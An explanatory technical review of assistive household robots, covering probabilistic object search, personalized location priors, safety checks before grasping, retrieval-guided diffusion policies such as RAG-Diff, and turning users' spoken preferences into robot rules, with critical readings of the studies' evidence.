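Suppose a mug is on the drying rack with probability 0.6, on the desk with 0.3 and on the table with 0.1. The robot looks at the rack and sees no mug. Its detector misses a mug that is there 10% of the time, so the mug could still be on the rack. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance of this result if the mug were in that place, then divides by the total, 0.46:

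| Place | Before | Chance of seeing no mug on the rack | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Desk | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Table | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The robot therefore goes to the desk. If it sees no mug there either, the table becomes the best choice at 0.53, ahead of the rack at 0.32. If it sees no mug on the table, each place has had one miss and the probabilities return to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The robot would then repeat the same round forever.

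The calculation needs a fourth possibility, that the mug is somewhere else. If its probability starts at 5% and the other three shrink in proportion, it rises to 34% after the three misses. Once this probability reaches some threshold, the robot should stop searching and ask the user. The robot should also look from a new angle when it returns to the rack, because whatever hid the mug the first time will probably hide it again.

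Distance can change the search order. If the desk is 40 seconds away and the table 10, the probability of finding the object per second of travel is 0.016 for the desk and 0.022 for the table, so the robot might check the table on the way to save time.

*CMAR-search* (2026) follows a similar order without this arithmetic. The robot first checks the area and the container where it last saw the object. If the object isn't there, the robot uses a language model to suggest other areas based on how people usually use such objects.

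### When a resident's habits should override general expectations

The starting probabilities can be based on most homes or on what is known about this resident. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, propose choosing between these based on how fixed an object's place is. They asked 200 people online where they keep 15 everyday objects, what is usually nearby, and how fixed each object's place is on a scale from 1 to 5. The participants also filled in a short personality questionnaire.

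The average answer about fixedness, ρ, determines how much weight α goes to the personal prediction:

p(room) = α · p_personal(room) + (1 − α) · p_general(room)

α = (4.3 − ρ) / (4.3 − 3.8), limited to values between 0 and 1

A toothbrush scores above 4.3, so the robot ignores personal information when choosing a room for it. A phone scores below 3.8, so the robot uses only the personal prediction. For an object that scores 4.05, the robot gives the personal and non-personal predictions equal weight.

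The researchers had no long-term records from real homes, so they fine-tuned a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the survey answers and used it to generate two weeks of object placements for 16 personality profiles in five simulated homes. After automatic checks, 27,976 placements remained. The researchers then trained a network to predict rooms and neighboring objects from the personality scores, and tested it on generated placements held out from training.

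Phones, water bottles and notebooks had the least fixed places. For these objects, the personal prediction was the right room 61.0% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the general prediction. For objects with fixed places, both were right about 78% of the time. The combined method reduced search effort, measured by rooms visited and wasted checks beside the wrong objects, by 7.8% overall and by 12.0% for phones, water bottles and notebooks.

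Weighting by fixedness is sensible, but this evidence for it is weak. Using the personal prediction for every object already lowered search effort by 7.3%, so the weighting added only half a percentage point. Personality also affects object locations in the test data partly because the language model received a personality profile when it invented them. In a blind comparison, people chose the personal prediction over the general one in only 36.3% of decided cases for the least fixed objects and 28.4% for the most fixed. Li and colleagues argue that the difference between these figures is what matters, but most judgements favored the general prediction even for a phone.

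A robot that stays in one home can skip the personality test and count its own sightings. A standard way to combine them with general expectations is

p(place) = (sightings in that place + k · p_general(place)) / (all sightings + k)

where k says how many sightings the general expectation is worth. Suppose mugs in general are on the rack with probability 0.8 and on the desk or the table with 0.1 each, and k is 5. The robot has seen this mug ten times, five times on the rack, four on the desk and once on the table. The rack then gets (5 + 4)/15 = 0.6, the desk 0.3 and the table 0.1, the starting values in the search example. As sightings accumulate, the resident's habits take over. A large k suits toothbrushes and a small one suits phones.

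Counting also reflects influences that a personality score does not. For example, a disabled person's belongings may be kept within their reach or wherever a caregiver puts them. Li and colleagues list accessibility among the factors their profiles leave out.

### What to check before reaching

A wrong memory does little harm if it only sends the robot to look in the wrong place. It can do much more harm if the arm reaches for a remembered point, because something else may be there by now. The stored position is also too coarse for grasping. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, all systems used voxels 5 cm wide, and an error in the robot's own position adds to that. The robot should therefore use memory to choose where to look and a fresh image to decide where to grasp. This also keeps the tests done before delivery valid, since the grasping software works from a live view regardless of what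 is stored.

In DREAM, once the robot has parked near the object, its wrist camera takes a new image, and the software outlines the object and calculates possible grasps from that image alone. The robot picked up the object in 65 of 69 attempts. Looking again during the grasp also helps. In 30 tabletop trials by Cho and colleagues, success rose from 53% to 77% when the video model could correct the gripper on the way, though each trial took five seconds longer.

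The first failure to guard against is relying on an outdated position. In a simulated test in *OmniNav* (2026), a robot whose memory did not update drove to the object's old location and failed. DREAM takes a focused look when it comes within 2 m of the remembered place. If the object appears more than 0.5 m from there, the software discards the old position and plans again. This tolerance is fine for driving, but the software would keep the old position of a mug that somebody had pushed 30 cm along the counter. The arm should therefore follow a stricter rule and reach only if the wrist camera currently shows the object.

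A robot needs to compare details to tell similar objects apart. Banwasi and colleagues asked a robot to go to "John's cup", which had his name printed on it. The robot succeeded in all five trials when its memory entries were linked to stored images, but scored 0.60 when it had only labels, positions and properties. Before reaching for an object, an assistive robot should compare the live view with the stored picture of the right one. If two candidates match about equally well, it should show both to the user and let them choose.

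A robot fetching medicine needs more than a good match on appearance to avoid bringing another person's, because two residents may have the same type of bottle in the same cabinet. None of these experiments tested this, so the check described here is based on reasoning about the harm. The robot should read the name, drug and strength on the label and compare them with a list approved by the user or a caregiver, ignoring where the bottle usually stands. If it can't read the label, or anything differs, it should leave the bottle where it is and call someone. Ordinary code should enforce this as a hard limit, and the user should see the label before taking anything.

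An object may also be where the robot expects it but next to the user's hand, so checks on the object alone would miss the danger. Someone with a spinal cord injury may be unable to move their hand away or feel the gripper touch it. The software therefore needs to find the person's hands and arms in the fresh image and measure how close any part of the robot arm would come to them along its planned path. If it would come closer than the tested clearance, the robot should choose another approach or ask before moving. If the robot can't see where the hand is, it should treat the path as blocked.

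The hand may move after this check. A video model like BINDER's is too slow to be the only protection. It works on one-second clips and needs about half a second to process each, and in those 1.5 seconds an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels about 37 cm. The force limit and the stop button therefore have to work when the arm reaches for a mug, just as they do near the mouth.

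## Retrieving stored demonstrations to guide a fixed policy

After a robot finds the washcloth and the user's arm, it still has to wipe the way the user likes. A number can express some preferences, such as the highest comfortable force, but others, such as how to stroke around a sore elbow, are easier to show than to describe. A stored demonstration can capture both kinds if it pairs a recorded movement with a label for the user's preference. Ye and colleagues built RAG-Diff around such pairs and tested it on people in a bed-bathing task.

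### Replaying, showing or training

The simplest way to use a recording is to replay it. Motion primitives are a refined form of replay with a movable goal. *RICL* tested a cruder form, in which the robot repeatedly finds the stored image most like the current one and carries out the action recorded with it. This did so badly on simple tabletop tasks that *RICL* left it out of the harder ones. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (Choi, Han and Yun, 2026) describes R+X, a system that retrieves everyday videos of people and executes the movements directly. Software can check a replayed path before the arm moves, but plain replay does not adjust when the plate is at a different angle than in the recording.

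A robot can also give the recording to a fixed network as extra input, or context. The network then generates a new movement that can resemble the recording but still fit the current scene.

Other systems use retrieval to collect training data. STRAP, which Choi and colleagues also describe, searches old recordings for passages that match the new task and trains a specialist policy on them. Unlike replaying demonstrations or supplying them as context, this changes the weights, so an assistive robot that used STRAP would need new tests.

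### What RAG-Diff stores and how it searches

Ye and colleagues first train a diffusion policy on general demonstrations and freeze it. They then cut the same demonstrations into short overlapping windows and store each window as a memory entry. For bed bathing, an entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example | What the robot uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | A list of numbers that summarizes the images | Finding the entry |
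| Recent camera images | The washcloth above the forearm | Context for the network |
| Joint positions and the person's pose | The arm lying flat | Context for the network |
| The actions that followed | The next positions of the washcloth | Context for the network |
| Preference | At most 6 newtons; avoid the rash near the elbow | Setting the penalties |

To search the memory, a frozen vision-language model turns each recent image into a vector. The software averages these vectors and scales the result to length 1, which gives the query q. The cosine similarity between the query and a stored embedding qᵢ is then

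sim(q, qᵢ) = q · qᵢ

The similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the two-number vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The robot retrieves the entries with the highest similarity.

The search compares only images. The entry also contains the joint positions and the person's pose, but these do not affect the match, and neither does the time of day or how the user feels.

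### Two passes through the same network

At each denoising step of a diffusion policy, the network looks at the half-finished movement and the camera images and predicts the noise that remains. RAG-Diff runs this prediction twice. In one pass, the network receives its ordinary inputs, and in the other it also receives the retrieved example. The software mixes the two results:

ε_mix = ε_base + w · (ε_example − ε_base)

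Here ε_base is the noise predicted without the example, ε_example is the noise predicted with it, and w is the guidance strength. Suppose the two predictions for one coordinate are 0.40 and 0.10. With w = 0, the mixture is 0.40, and the robot behaves as it would without a memory. With w = 0.5, the mixture is 0.25, and with w = 1, it is 0.10. With w = 2, it is −0.20, which exaggerates the effect of the example.

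The network did not need extra training to accept the example, because it has the same format as the network's usual inputs. The first examples come from the demonstrations that trained the policy, so they mostly help it choose among movements it has already learned, which is easier than learning a new task from examples.

### Penalties for force and for areas to avoid

An example of gentle wiping makes gentle wiping more likely, but it does not tell the policy how much force is too much. RAG-Diff therefore also computes a penalty from the preference in the retrieved entry. For this it needs to know where the half-finished movement is heading, which it estimates as

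â = (a − √(1 − ᾱ) · ε_base) / √ᾱ

where a is the noisy movement at this step and ᾱ is a number that rises from near 0, when a is almost pure noise, to 1, when the movement is finished. A small separate network predicts the contact force f̂ at each point of â. With a force limit F, the penalty is

J_force = Σ max(0, f̂ − F)²

If F is 6 newtons, a predicted force of 8 newtons adds 4 to the penalty, 6.5 newtons adds 0.25, and anything up to 6 newtons adds nothing. For an area to avoid, d is the distance from the tool to the edge of the area, negative inside it, and m is a safety margin:

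J_avoid = Σ max(0, m − d)²

With a margin of 3 cm, a washcloth 1 cm outside the rash adds a penalty of 4, while a washcloth 1 cm inside it adds 16. The penalty depends only on the tool's position, so another part of the robot arm could still brush against the rash.

The software adds up the penalties, with a weight for each, and calculates the gradient ∇J, the direction in which the total rises fastest. It then corrects the predicted noise:

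ε_total = ε_mix + w_J · (√ᾱ / √(1 − ᾱ)) · ∇J

If we put this correction into the formula for â, the square roots cancel and the estimated movement shifts by −w_J · ∇J. This small step lowers J by moving toward less force or away from the rash. Ye and colleagues found that the example works best early, while the movement is still vague, and the penalties work best late, when a violation is easier to locate.

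The push weakens as the force approaches the limit, because the gradient is proportional to the excess. At 6.5 newtons it is a quarter as strong as at 8, if the force responds equally to movement at both. The policy's own tendency does not weaken in the same way. In a simplified example, suppose the policy tends toward 8 newtons and the result minimizes (f − 8)² + 3(f − 6)². The minimum is at 6.5 newtons, half a newton above the user's limit of 6. A larger weight on the limit brings the force closer to it but can also distort the wiping. The predicted force may also be wrong.

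### When a new preference replaces an old one

If the user says "gentler" during a wash, RAG-Diff has to decide where to keep the new preference. It finds the most similar entry, with similarity s, and compares s with a threshold δ:

- If s ≥ δ, the software treats the scene as one it knows and overwrites the preference in that entry.
- If s < δ, it adds a new entry with the current images, actions and preference.

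Ye and colleagues examined the distribution of similarities and set the threshold δ in the gap between close and poor matches. This keeps the memory small and gives priority to the newest preference. It also assumes that scenes that look alike call for the same preference.

That assumption can fail for the kind of user the system is meant for. The RAG-Diff team give the example of someone with spasticity who tolerates firmer washing in the morning, after stretching and medication, than later in the day. In the following illustration, δ is 0.90:

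| Time | Request | Similarity to nearest entry | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday evening, arm stiff | "Gentler", 5 newtons | 0.70 | The robot adds an entry with 5 newtons |
| Tuesday morning, after stretching | "Firmer", 9 newtons | 0.97 | 9 newtons overwrites 5 |
| Tuesday evening, arm stiff again | None yet | 0.97 | The robot starts washing with a limit of 9 newtons |

Users can correct excess force only if they feel it, and someone with reduced sensation in the arm may not. Raising the threshold to δ = 0.99 would not solve this, because the robot would keep both entries, and a small change in the light could determine which one it retrieves in the evening.

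Overwriting also changes only the preference, not the stored actions. After Monday's and Tuesday's requests, the entry pairs a movement recorded during gentle washing with a label of 9 newtons, so the example and the penalty no longer describe the same behavior.

A safer memory would store every preference with its date and the user's condition. A similar dated history of sightings helped robots find objects when an illness returned. The robot could lower the force as soon as the user asks, but raise it only for the current session unless the user confirms the change for other days. Each session would then start from the lowest recent value that suits the user's reported condition.

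### Results in simulation, on a manikin and with people

The team compared the full method with the frozen policy, with each half of the method alone, and with a policy steered by a separately trained classifier. A bath counted as successful if the robot removed more than 75% of the paint on the arm. The results for bed bathing were:

| Method | Success in simulation | Force violation score | Avoided-area violation score | Success on a manikin |
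|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 5 of 10 |
| Classifier guidance | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 5 of 10 |
| Examples only | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 6 of 10 |
| Penalties only | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 5 of 10 |
| RAG-Diff | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 7 of 10 |

The examples helped the robot finish the wash but hardly changed how often it broke the user's limits. The penalties reduced violations by about half. RAG-Diff combined the two benefits, though it still failed in about a quarter of the simulated baths and did not eliminate violations.

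The increase from 5 to 7 successes on the manikin is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good methods with ten trials each would differ by at least this much about two thirds of the time. The manikin's force and avoided-area scores are also identical to the simulated ones for every method, including the standard deviations. Separate physical measurements would be very unlikely to match so exactly, so these scores do not show that the penalties work on a real arm.

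In three other simulated tasks, success rose from 0.61 to 0.81 for handing over medicine, from 0.61 to 0.83 for serving a dish without blocking the person's view, and from 0.43 to 0.84 for cleaning a shelf. The shelf result is less impressive than it looks because the stain was only on the shelf the user wanted cleaned, so a robot that did not know the preference failed whenever it went to the other shelf.

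The robot then wiped washable paint off one arm of each of eleven people. Nine were adults without impairments, with an average age of 22, who wore a therapy band that restricted their movement. The other two were 63 and 64. Before the wash, the robot pressed on each person's arm with increasing force until they said it was becoming uncomfortable, and the software recorded that force as their limit. Because the limit is enforced through a soft penalty, the force may settle slightly above it, and a limit set at the point of discomfort leaves no margin for this.

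Each participant tried RAG-Diff and the classifier method and could ask for changes during the wash. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated RAG-Diff 4.42 for comfort and the classifier method 3.09. For adapting to their preferences, the ratings were 4.29 and 1.82. They preferred RAG-Diff in 82% of comparisons, including all of those where their preferences changed.

But the classifier method could not adapt during use. The team had trained it in advance with a limit of 10 newtons and an area around the armpit to avoid. Participants who asked it for a gentler touch got no response, so the large gap in the adaptation rating was almost inevitable. The study shows that people value a robot that responds to their requests, but not that the robot needs a memory of demonstrations to do so.

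A more useful comparison would be a robot with the same penalties and a force limit the user can change from a menu. In simulation, the penalties alone kept force violations almost as low as the full method did. The memory may still save the user from repeating a request each time the washcloth returns to the same spot, but the study did not measure that benefit separately.

### Wrong matches and movements the policy does not know

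Ye and colleagues report failures when two scenes looked alike but required different behavior. If the robot retrieves the wrong preference, the penalties still work, but they steer it toward the wrong target. For example, a couple might use the same bed for washing when only one of them has a rash. An image search could retrieve the wrong person's entry, so the robot should select the user's memory before it searches.

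Language can narrow the search but has the same weakness. When people asked for a drink by a distinctive name, the robot brought the right one in all five trials. But a vague description such as "robot arm with a can" matched pictures of a juice box and a cola can equally well.

The retrieved movement can also be unlike anything in the policy's training. The frozen network still produces an output, but there is no reason to expect it to be sensible. In RAG-Diff, the threshold δ determines only where the software stores a new preference. The search returns the nearest entry even when it is a poor match, and the paper leaves detecting such cases to future work. A second threshold could make the robot ignore weak matches and use the unguided policy, as long as the force limit still applies when the example is ignored.

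The force limit should therefore not depend on the search. The controller can enforce a tested maximum for everyone and a lower personal maximum that the user confirmed for this session. A retrieved preference could lower the force further but never raise it above the personal maximum. The soft penalties would then make the wash comfortable, and the controller would stop the arm if they failed.

### Training a model to use examples

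RAG-Diff adjusts how the policy performs a task it already knows. A user may also want the robot to do something new, such as open a particular lunchbox. Several groups have tried to teach vision-language-action models new tasks by retrieving a few demonstrations, an approach called in-context learning.

*RICL* first trained a π0 model to use context, with 400 demonstrations from 20 tasks. The developers then froze the model and gave it 20 demonstrations for each of eight new tasks. On a real arm, it completed 31.25% of the runs, compared with 2.5% for the original model without retrieval. It reached an intermediate stage in up to 83.75% of runs, compared with 21.25% for the original. Stopping partway may only waste time when a robot is moving a plate, but it could leave a person half dressed.

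The model did better with more demonstrations, and at least ten seemed necessary. With only five, it began to behave like the original model, and in one run it moved an apple when told to move the plate under the apple. Someone had to record each demonstration by steering the robot remotely, and the model still failed when the camera's position or the scene changed a lot.

The model did not always copy its examples. In all 20 demonstrations of moving a plate, the gripper reached into hollows in the plate. In one test, the robot instead closed its gripper and pushed the plate from the side. This worked, but engineers who have reviewed every recording still do not know every movement the robot may make.

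In *RA-VLA*, Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) identify two reasons such models get so little from their examples. An image search can return a scene that looks right but shows a different movement, and the model may ignore the example and repeat a behavior from its training. For instance, one model told to turn on a stove went to pick up a bowl.

To improve the search, the team aligned the movements in pairs of recordings of the same task using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses time until two sequences line up. They then trained the search network to give matching moments similar embeddings. On ten simulated tasks, this raised the success rate from 10.2% with an ordinary image search to 53.2%.

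To make the model pay attention to the examples, they compared its prediction error with relevant and with random ones during training, and added the penalty

L = max(0, m − (E_random − E_relevant))

The penalty is zero only when relevant examples reduce the error by at least m. A model that ignores its examples has the same error with or without relevant ones, so it receives the full penalty m. Without the penalty, the success rate on the same ten tasks was only 9.8%.

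Jang and colleagues also tested their own versions of RICL on 40 simulated tasks. The best averaged 20.9%, while RA-VLA reached 38.5%. However, they used a different base model and only three demonstrations per task, fewer than the ten RICL seems to need. RA-VLA may be better when demonstrations are scarce, but the test did not compare the two with 20 demonstrations per task.

A search that works well on images from demonstrations may get worse once the robot starts to act. When Liu and colleagues searched with images from successful demonstrations, 87% of the retrieved examples came from the right task, but only 52% did when they used images from the robot's own attempts. The search is least reliable when the robot has drifted off course and most needs help, because the robot then sees scenes that nobody demonstrated.

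Demonstrations from another task are not always harmful. The robot turned on a stove in every run while mostly retrieving demonstrations of turning on a stove and then putting a pan on it. It also succeeded in some runs where the search confused putting a bowl in a drawer with putting it on top of the cabinet. Adding the robot's joint state to the search did not improve success, even though this improved the ranking of demonstrations in an offline test. Engineers should therefore judge a search by how well the robot performs with the demonstrations it retrieves.

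Recording demonstrations could become easier if a caregiver could use their own hand instead of steering the arm. Choi and colleagues train a policy once on paired recordings from the robot and from an easier source, such as a human hand, and then freeze it. For a new task, people add only the easier kind of recording. The policy outputs a correction Δ to the retrieved movement:

action = recorded action + Δ

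It succeeded in 31.5% of trials on five new simulated tasks, compared with 26.0% for a competing method. *StellaVLA* (2026) instead turns each demonstration into a series of described subgoals and trains the model to use them. Both approaches need training before delivery, which is compatible with a fixed policy as long as engineers test the model after that training.

### Guiding a model without that training

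Some methods leave even the original training unchanged. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-VLA*, blend the model's action with a recorded one:

a_new = e^(−λd) · a_recorded + (1 − e^(−λd)) · a_base

Here d is the distance between matching points on the objects in the two scenes, and λ determines how quickly the recording's weight falls as d increases. With λ = 10, a distance of 0.05 gives the recording a weight of 61%, and a distance of 0.3 gives it 5%. The store holds 15 to 20 demonstrations per task. A blend can be worse than either action. If the recorded movement passes a cup on the left and the model's passes it on the right, the average may hit the cup.

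Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-then-Steer*, let the robot build its store from its own successes. The software retrieves similar moments, discards those whose movements disagree with the rest, and averages what remains. Refinement then starts from a mixture of this average and noise instead of pure noise:

x = (1 − t) · a_stored + t · noise

If the matches are close and consistent, t is small and the stored movement has a strong influence; otherwise, t moves toward 1. When no match passes the filters, the robot runs the original policy without guidance, a kind of fallback that RAG-Diff lacks. The original policy still needs hard limits.

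The gains were small because the base models could already do the tasks:

| System | Examples | Trained first to use them? | Success without retrieval | Success with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RICL*, eight tasks on a real arm | 20 per task | Yes | 2.5% | 31.25% |
| Jang and colleagues, 40 simulated tasks | 3 per task | Yes | 1.7% | 38.5% |
| Jang and colleagues, four tasks on a real arm | 4 per task | Yes | 8.3% | 56.3% |
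| Zhao and colleagues with π0, ten simulated tasks | The robot's own successes | No | 81.6% | 84.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues with π0.5, ten simulated tasks | The robot's own successes | No | 92.4% | 94.4% |

The rows come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They suggest that a model can become steadier at a familiar task without learning to use context, while the large gains on new tasks came from models that had learned to use it. None of the success rates on new tasks is high enough for a robot to attempt such a task unsupervised beside someone who cannot push it away. Performance on some tasks got worse even where the average rose slightly. With π0.5, success at putting a book in a holder fell from 100% to 92%.

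A model that follows its examples closely will also follow bad ones. Jang and colleagues warn that somebody could add harmful demonstrations to the store, and they recommend checking where recordings come from. In a home, a hurried caregiver is a more likely source of bad examples than an attacker. Zhao and colleagues describe a store that fills automatically, using a separate model to judge whether the task made progress. That model would accept a wash that removed all the paint but hurt the person's arm, so an assistive robot should also ask the user before keeping a recording.

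## Writing, storing and applying preference notes

Recording a demonstration is a lot of work for a preference that fits in one sentence. Someone who tells the robot "slower when you come from my left" has named the change and when it should apply. The robot can store this sentence as a preference note, but it also needs software that translates the words into a speed and recognizes when the situation occurs.

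### From a sentence to a slower arm

The note takes several forms on its way to the motors, and each can introduce an error:

| Form | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | "Slower when you come from my left" | The speech recognizer hears "lower" |
| Stored text | The user wants slower approaches from the left | A summary drops "from the left" |
| Rule | If the arm approaches the user and the gripper is on the user's left, speed = low | The rule uses the robot's left |
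| Decision | The camera locates the user, and the condition is true | The user has turned their head |
| Movement | The planner calculates a duration for low speed | The speed was already low, so nothing changes |

The rule needs an exact definition of "left". Seen from above, let f be the direction the user faces and r the line from the user to the gripper, with the y-axis 90 degrees counterclockwise from the x-axis. The gripper is on the user's left if

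fₓ·r_y − f_y·rₓ > 0

Suppose the user faces along the x-axis, so f = (1, 0), and the gripper is at r = (0.3, 0.4) meters. The result is 0.4, so the gripper is on the left. If the user turns their head 90 degrees to watch the gripper, and the software takes f from the head, then f = (0, 1) and the result is −0.3. The software would place the gripper on the right, and the arm would speed up because the user looked at it. The direction of the torso or wheelchair is a safer choice for f. The software should also determine the side once per movement, from the planned path, so that the arm does not change speed when it crosses the boundary.

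### Compiling the note or rereading it

In one design, a language model translates the note once into a rule about existing settings. Ordinary code checks the rule and applies it from then on. In the other design, the software stores the note as a sentence and gives it to a model, along with the current request and scene, whenever the robot makes a decision.

If a compiled rule is wrong, it makes the same mistake every time, so the user can notice it the first time the rule runs. A model that rereads the note each time may apply it correctly for days and then miss it. If the arm comes from the left 20 times a day and the model applies the note 98% of the time, the arm will come too fast about once every two and a half days, which is rare enough for the user to stop expecting it.

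Rereading a note is more flexible than compiling it into a rule. Given the note "keep back when I have visitors", a model can judge from a camera image whether visitors are present, while a compiled rule needs a visitor detector. If engineers have not built one, the software should reject the note instead of storing a rule that never takes effect. Silver and colleagues combine the two designs by letting a model read text inside a fixed planning constraint.

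Either way, the permitted range helps only when the model outputs a value for a setting, not when the text goes straight into a vision-language-action model's instruction.

### A rule from a few examples

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of a robot that writes its own preference notes. The user types a few examples of where things go, such as a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. A version of GPT-3 summarizes them as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. From this rule, the model infers that black socks go in the closet. Without the summary, it put them in the drawer with the white socks.

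The team tested the method on 96 written scenarios with 672 new objects:

| What the model had to go on | New objects in the right place |
|---|---|
| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The user's examples | 78.5% |
| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Summarizing clearly helped, but it also lost information. Using its own summary, the model put only 91.8% of the example objects where the user had said they belonged. A robot that kept the examples and checked them first would have placed all of those objects correctly.

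A real wheeled robot with a Kinova arm put 85.0% of 240 objects in the right place. The overhead camera located 92.5% of the objects, the classifier recognized the category of 95.5% of those, and the robot carried out 96.2% of the movements. These three rates multiply to 85.0%, and the rules gave the right choice for every object the camera had located. Short rules also made recognition easier because the classifier only had to tell apart categories such as light and dark clothing. Its accuracy fell to 70.7% when it had to choose among the names of all the objects in the scene.

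TidyBot also learned whether to place an object or toss it. The robot used the note to choose between these two movements, which engineers had already built, and could not use it to create a new one.

A few examples can support several rules. If a user asks the robot to slow down with a fork and later with a washcloth, and the arm came from the left both times, a model might write "slow with the fork and the washcloth" and omit the direction. The rule is plain text, so the user can correct it if the robot shows it to them before applying it.

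### From a reaction to a decision tree

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, compile notes for people with paralysis. Their software adjusts a mobile robot's speed, how often it announces what it is doing, and how far it stays from the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives a description of the user's condition and aids, the phases of the task, the permitted values of each setting and the user's reaction to watching the robot. It then works in three steps:

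1. It sorts the reaction under headings from the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a standard that therapists use to describe how a person's abilities, surroundings and habits affect daily life. A complaint that the robot feels unsafe on the left, for example, goes under the person's values and beliefs.
2. It writes down a default value for each setting, any exceptions, and the reason for each.
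3. It turns these statements into one decision tree per setting, made of yes-or-no questions that end in a permitted value.

For the example note, the speed tree would first check whether the robot is approaching the user. If not, the speed is medium. If so, the tree checks whether the robot is on the user's left and sets the speed to low or medium accordingly.

The reason matters because people can want a slower robot for different reasons. An announcement might work just as well as slowing down for someone the robot startles, but it would not work as well for someone who needs time to move their arm. In pilot tests, translating reactions directly into trees produced severe logical errors. But Shankar and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison, so it is unclear whether the clinical headings help or whether any intermediate step would do.

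Language models give different answers on different runs, so the software repeats the whole process ten times. Another model, GPT-5.1, then acts as judge and gives every tree 1 to 5 points on each of three criteria: each question tests a single observable condition, the branches are distinct, and every path ends in a permitted value. The score of a candidate is

S = sum of the points over all trees and criteria

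With three trees, the maximum score is 3 × 3 × 5 = 45. The software picks the candidate with the highest score, or the earliest in a tie, and asks for human review if none has a perfect score. When the team damaged trees in 360 ways, the judge scored them with 96.94% accuracy. Ordinary code could check without error whether every path ends in a permitted value, so a language model is needed only to judge the wording of the questions.

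### A well-formed tree with the wrong preference

The judge's instructions are to ignore clinical logic and score only structure, so a tree that slows the robot down on the robot's own left would get full marks, as would one that speeds it up.

Generating ten candidate trees does not solve this. Suppose all ten are well formed, but seven use the user's left and three use the robot's. The software takes the first one, so if the order is random and the user meant their own left, it has a 30% chance of being wrong. Comparing what the trees do would be better. Three yes-or-no conditions allow only 2³ = 8 situations, so the software can run all ten trees through each situation and ask the user about those where the trees disagree. This works only if the trees use the same conditions, and it can't reveal a misunderstanding that all ten share.

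### Ten people with paralysis

Shankar and colleagues tested how tiring it is to state preferences in this way. They recruited ten adults, on average 45 years old, with partial or complete paralysis that limited the use of their arms. The participants watched videos of a Stretch 3 robot fetching things in a kitchen and approaching a user. A person remotely controlled the arm, while the robot drove and made announcements by itself. Each participant gave their preferences in three ways:

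| Method | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Yes |
| Choosing between pairs of configurations | 30 min, the time limit | About 41 of 153 comparisons |
| Spoken or typed reactions | 6 min 16 s | Yes |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Participants rated the open reactions as less demanding than the comparisons on every workload measure. They could say as little as they liked, and their answers ranged from 4 to 226 words.

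But 153 comparisons are too many to ask of a tired person at home, and the test did not include methods that choose only the most informative pairs. The questionnaire is a more realistic alternative to open reactions, and it was two minutes faster. Open reactions scored better on mental and physical demand but slightly worse on effort and frustration. The team attributes the worse scores to one participant who had just done the comparisons, and the difference reverses without that person. With ten participants, the two methods are too close to rank. However, the questionnaire needs new questions for every new robot ability, which is a good reason to prefer speech as the number of settings grows.

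Three occupational therapists then rated how well the model's reasoning followed the clinical framework, used its terms and kept to what the user had said. They also rated the finished rules for safety and fit with the user's wishes. On a five-point scale, all three scores were within one point of each other in 93.3% of cases for the reasoning and 90.0% for the rules. These percentages measure only how closely the therapists agreed, since three scores of 2 would also count as agreement. The team reports that the ratings were also favorable. The therapists criticized the model for misusing some terms, not anticipating needs from the diagnosis, and not planning for fewer announcements as the user gets used to the robot.

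Two experts also traced all 42 of the model's statements about preferences into the trees and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7% at 95% confidence. Participants mostly found the resulting rules appropriate and said they would use the robot with them. But they never saw the robot follow the rules, and someone who approves "low speed" on paper might still find the robot too fast.

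### Remembering what things mean

A robot that rereads its notes has to use the right one for the task. In *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a test called MEMENTO, in which a simulated Spot robot moves household objects. The robot first receives a fully detailed instruction, then later gets the same task in a form that depends on memory, such as a request for "my favorite cup" when a similar cup is nearby. The software always includes the right memory among the five it retrieves, and the robot sees and moves perfectly, so mistakes come from the language model that plans the task.

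| Model | All details given | One memory needed | Two memories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |

These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. The percentages for two memories also seem to come from only 36 tasks. Still, every model did much worse when it had to combine memories. A request such as "bring my cup the way I like it" requires this, because one note identifies the cup and another describes the approach.

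The models were better at recalling what an object meant than at recalling routines. When asked to set up for playtime, one relied on common sense and put the toys on a table in the TV room, although its memory recorded that the user wanted them on the bench. In another case, common sense matched the user's habit, so the robot succeeded without using its memory. Engineers should therefore test notes with preferences that common sense wouldn't predict.

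Retrieving more memories lowered success, even though the right one was always among them. But retrieving fewer makes the search more likely to miss it. In a realistic search, three results included the right memory 86.1% of the time, and five included it 96.5%. Compiled rules avoid this trade-off because code can check every rule before each movement.

Summaries helped in TidyBot but not in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*. GPT-4o succeeded in 83.3% of tasks with either full histories or summaries, while the small Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.3% with full histories to 43.3% with summaries. The full histories had also shown the smaller model how to carry out a task. The team then kept the full histories and added a separate profile of the user's preferences, which improved all the models' performance.

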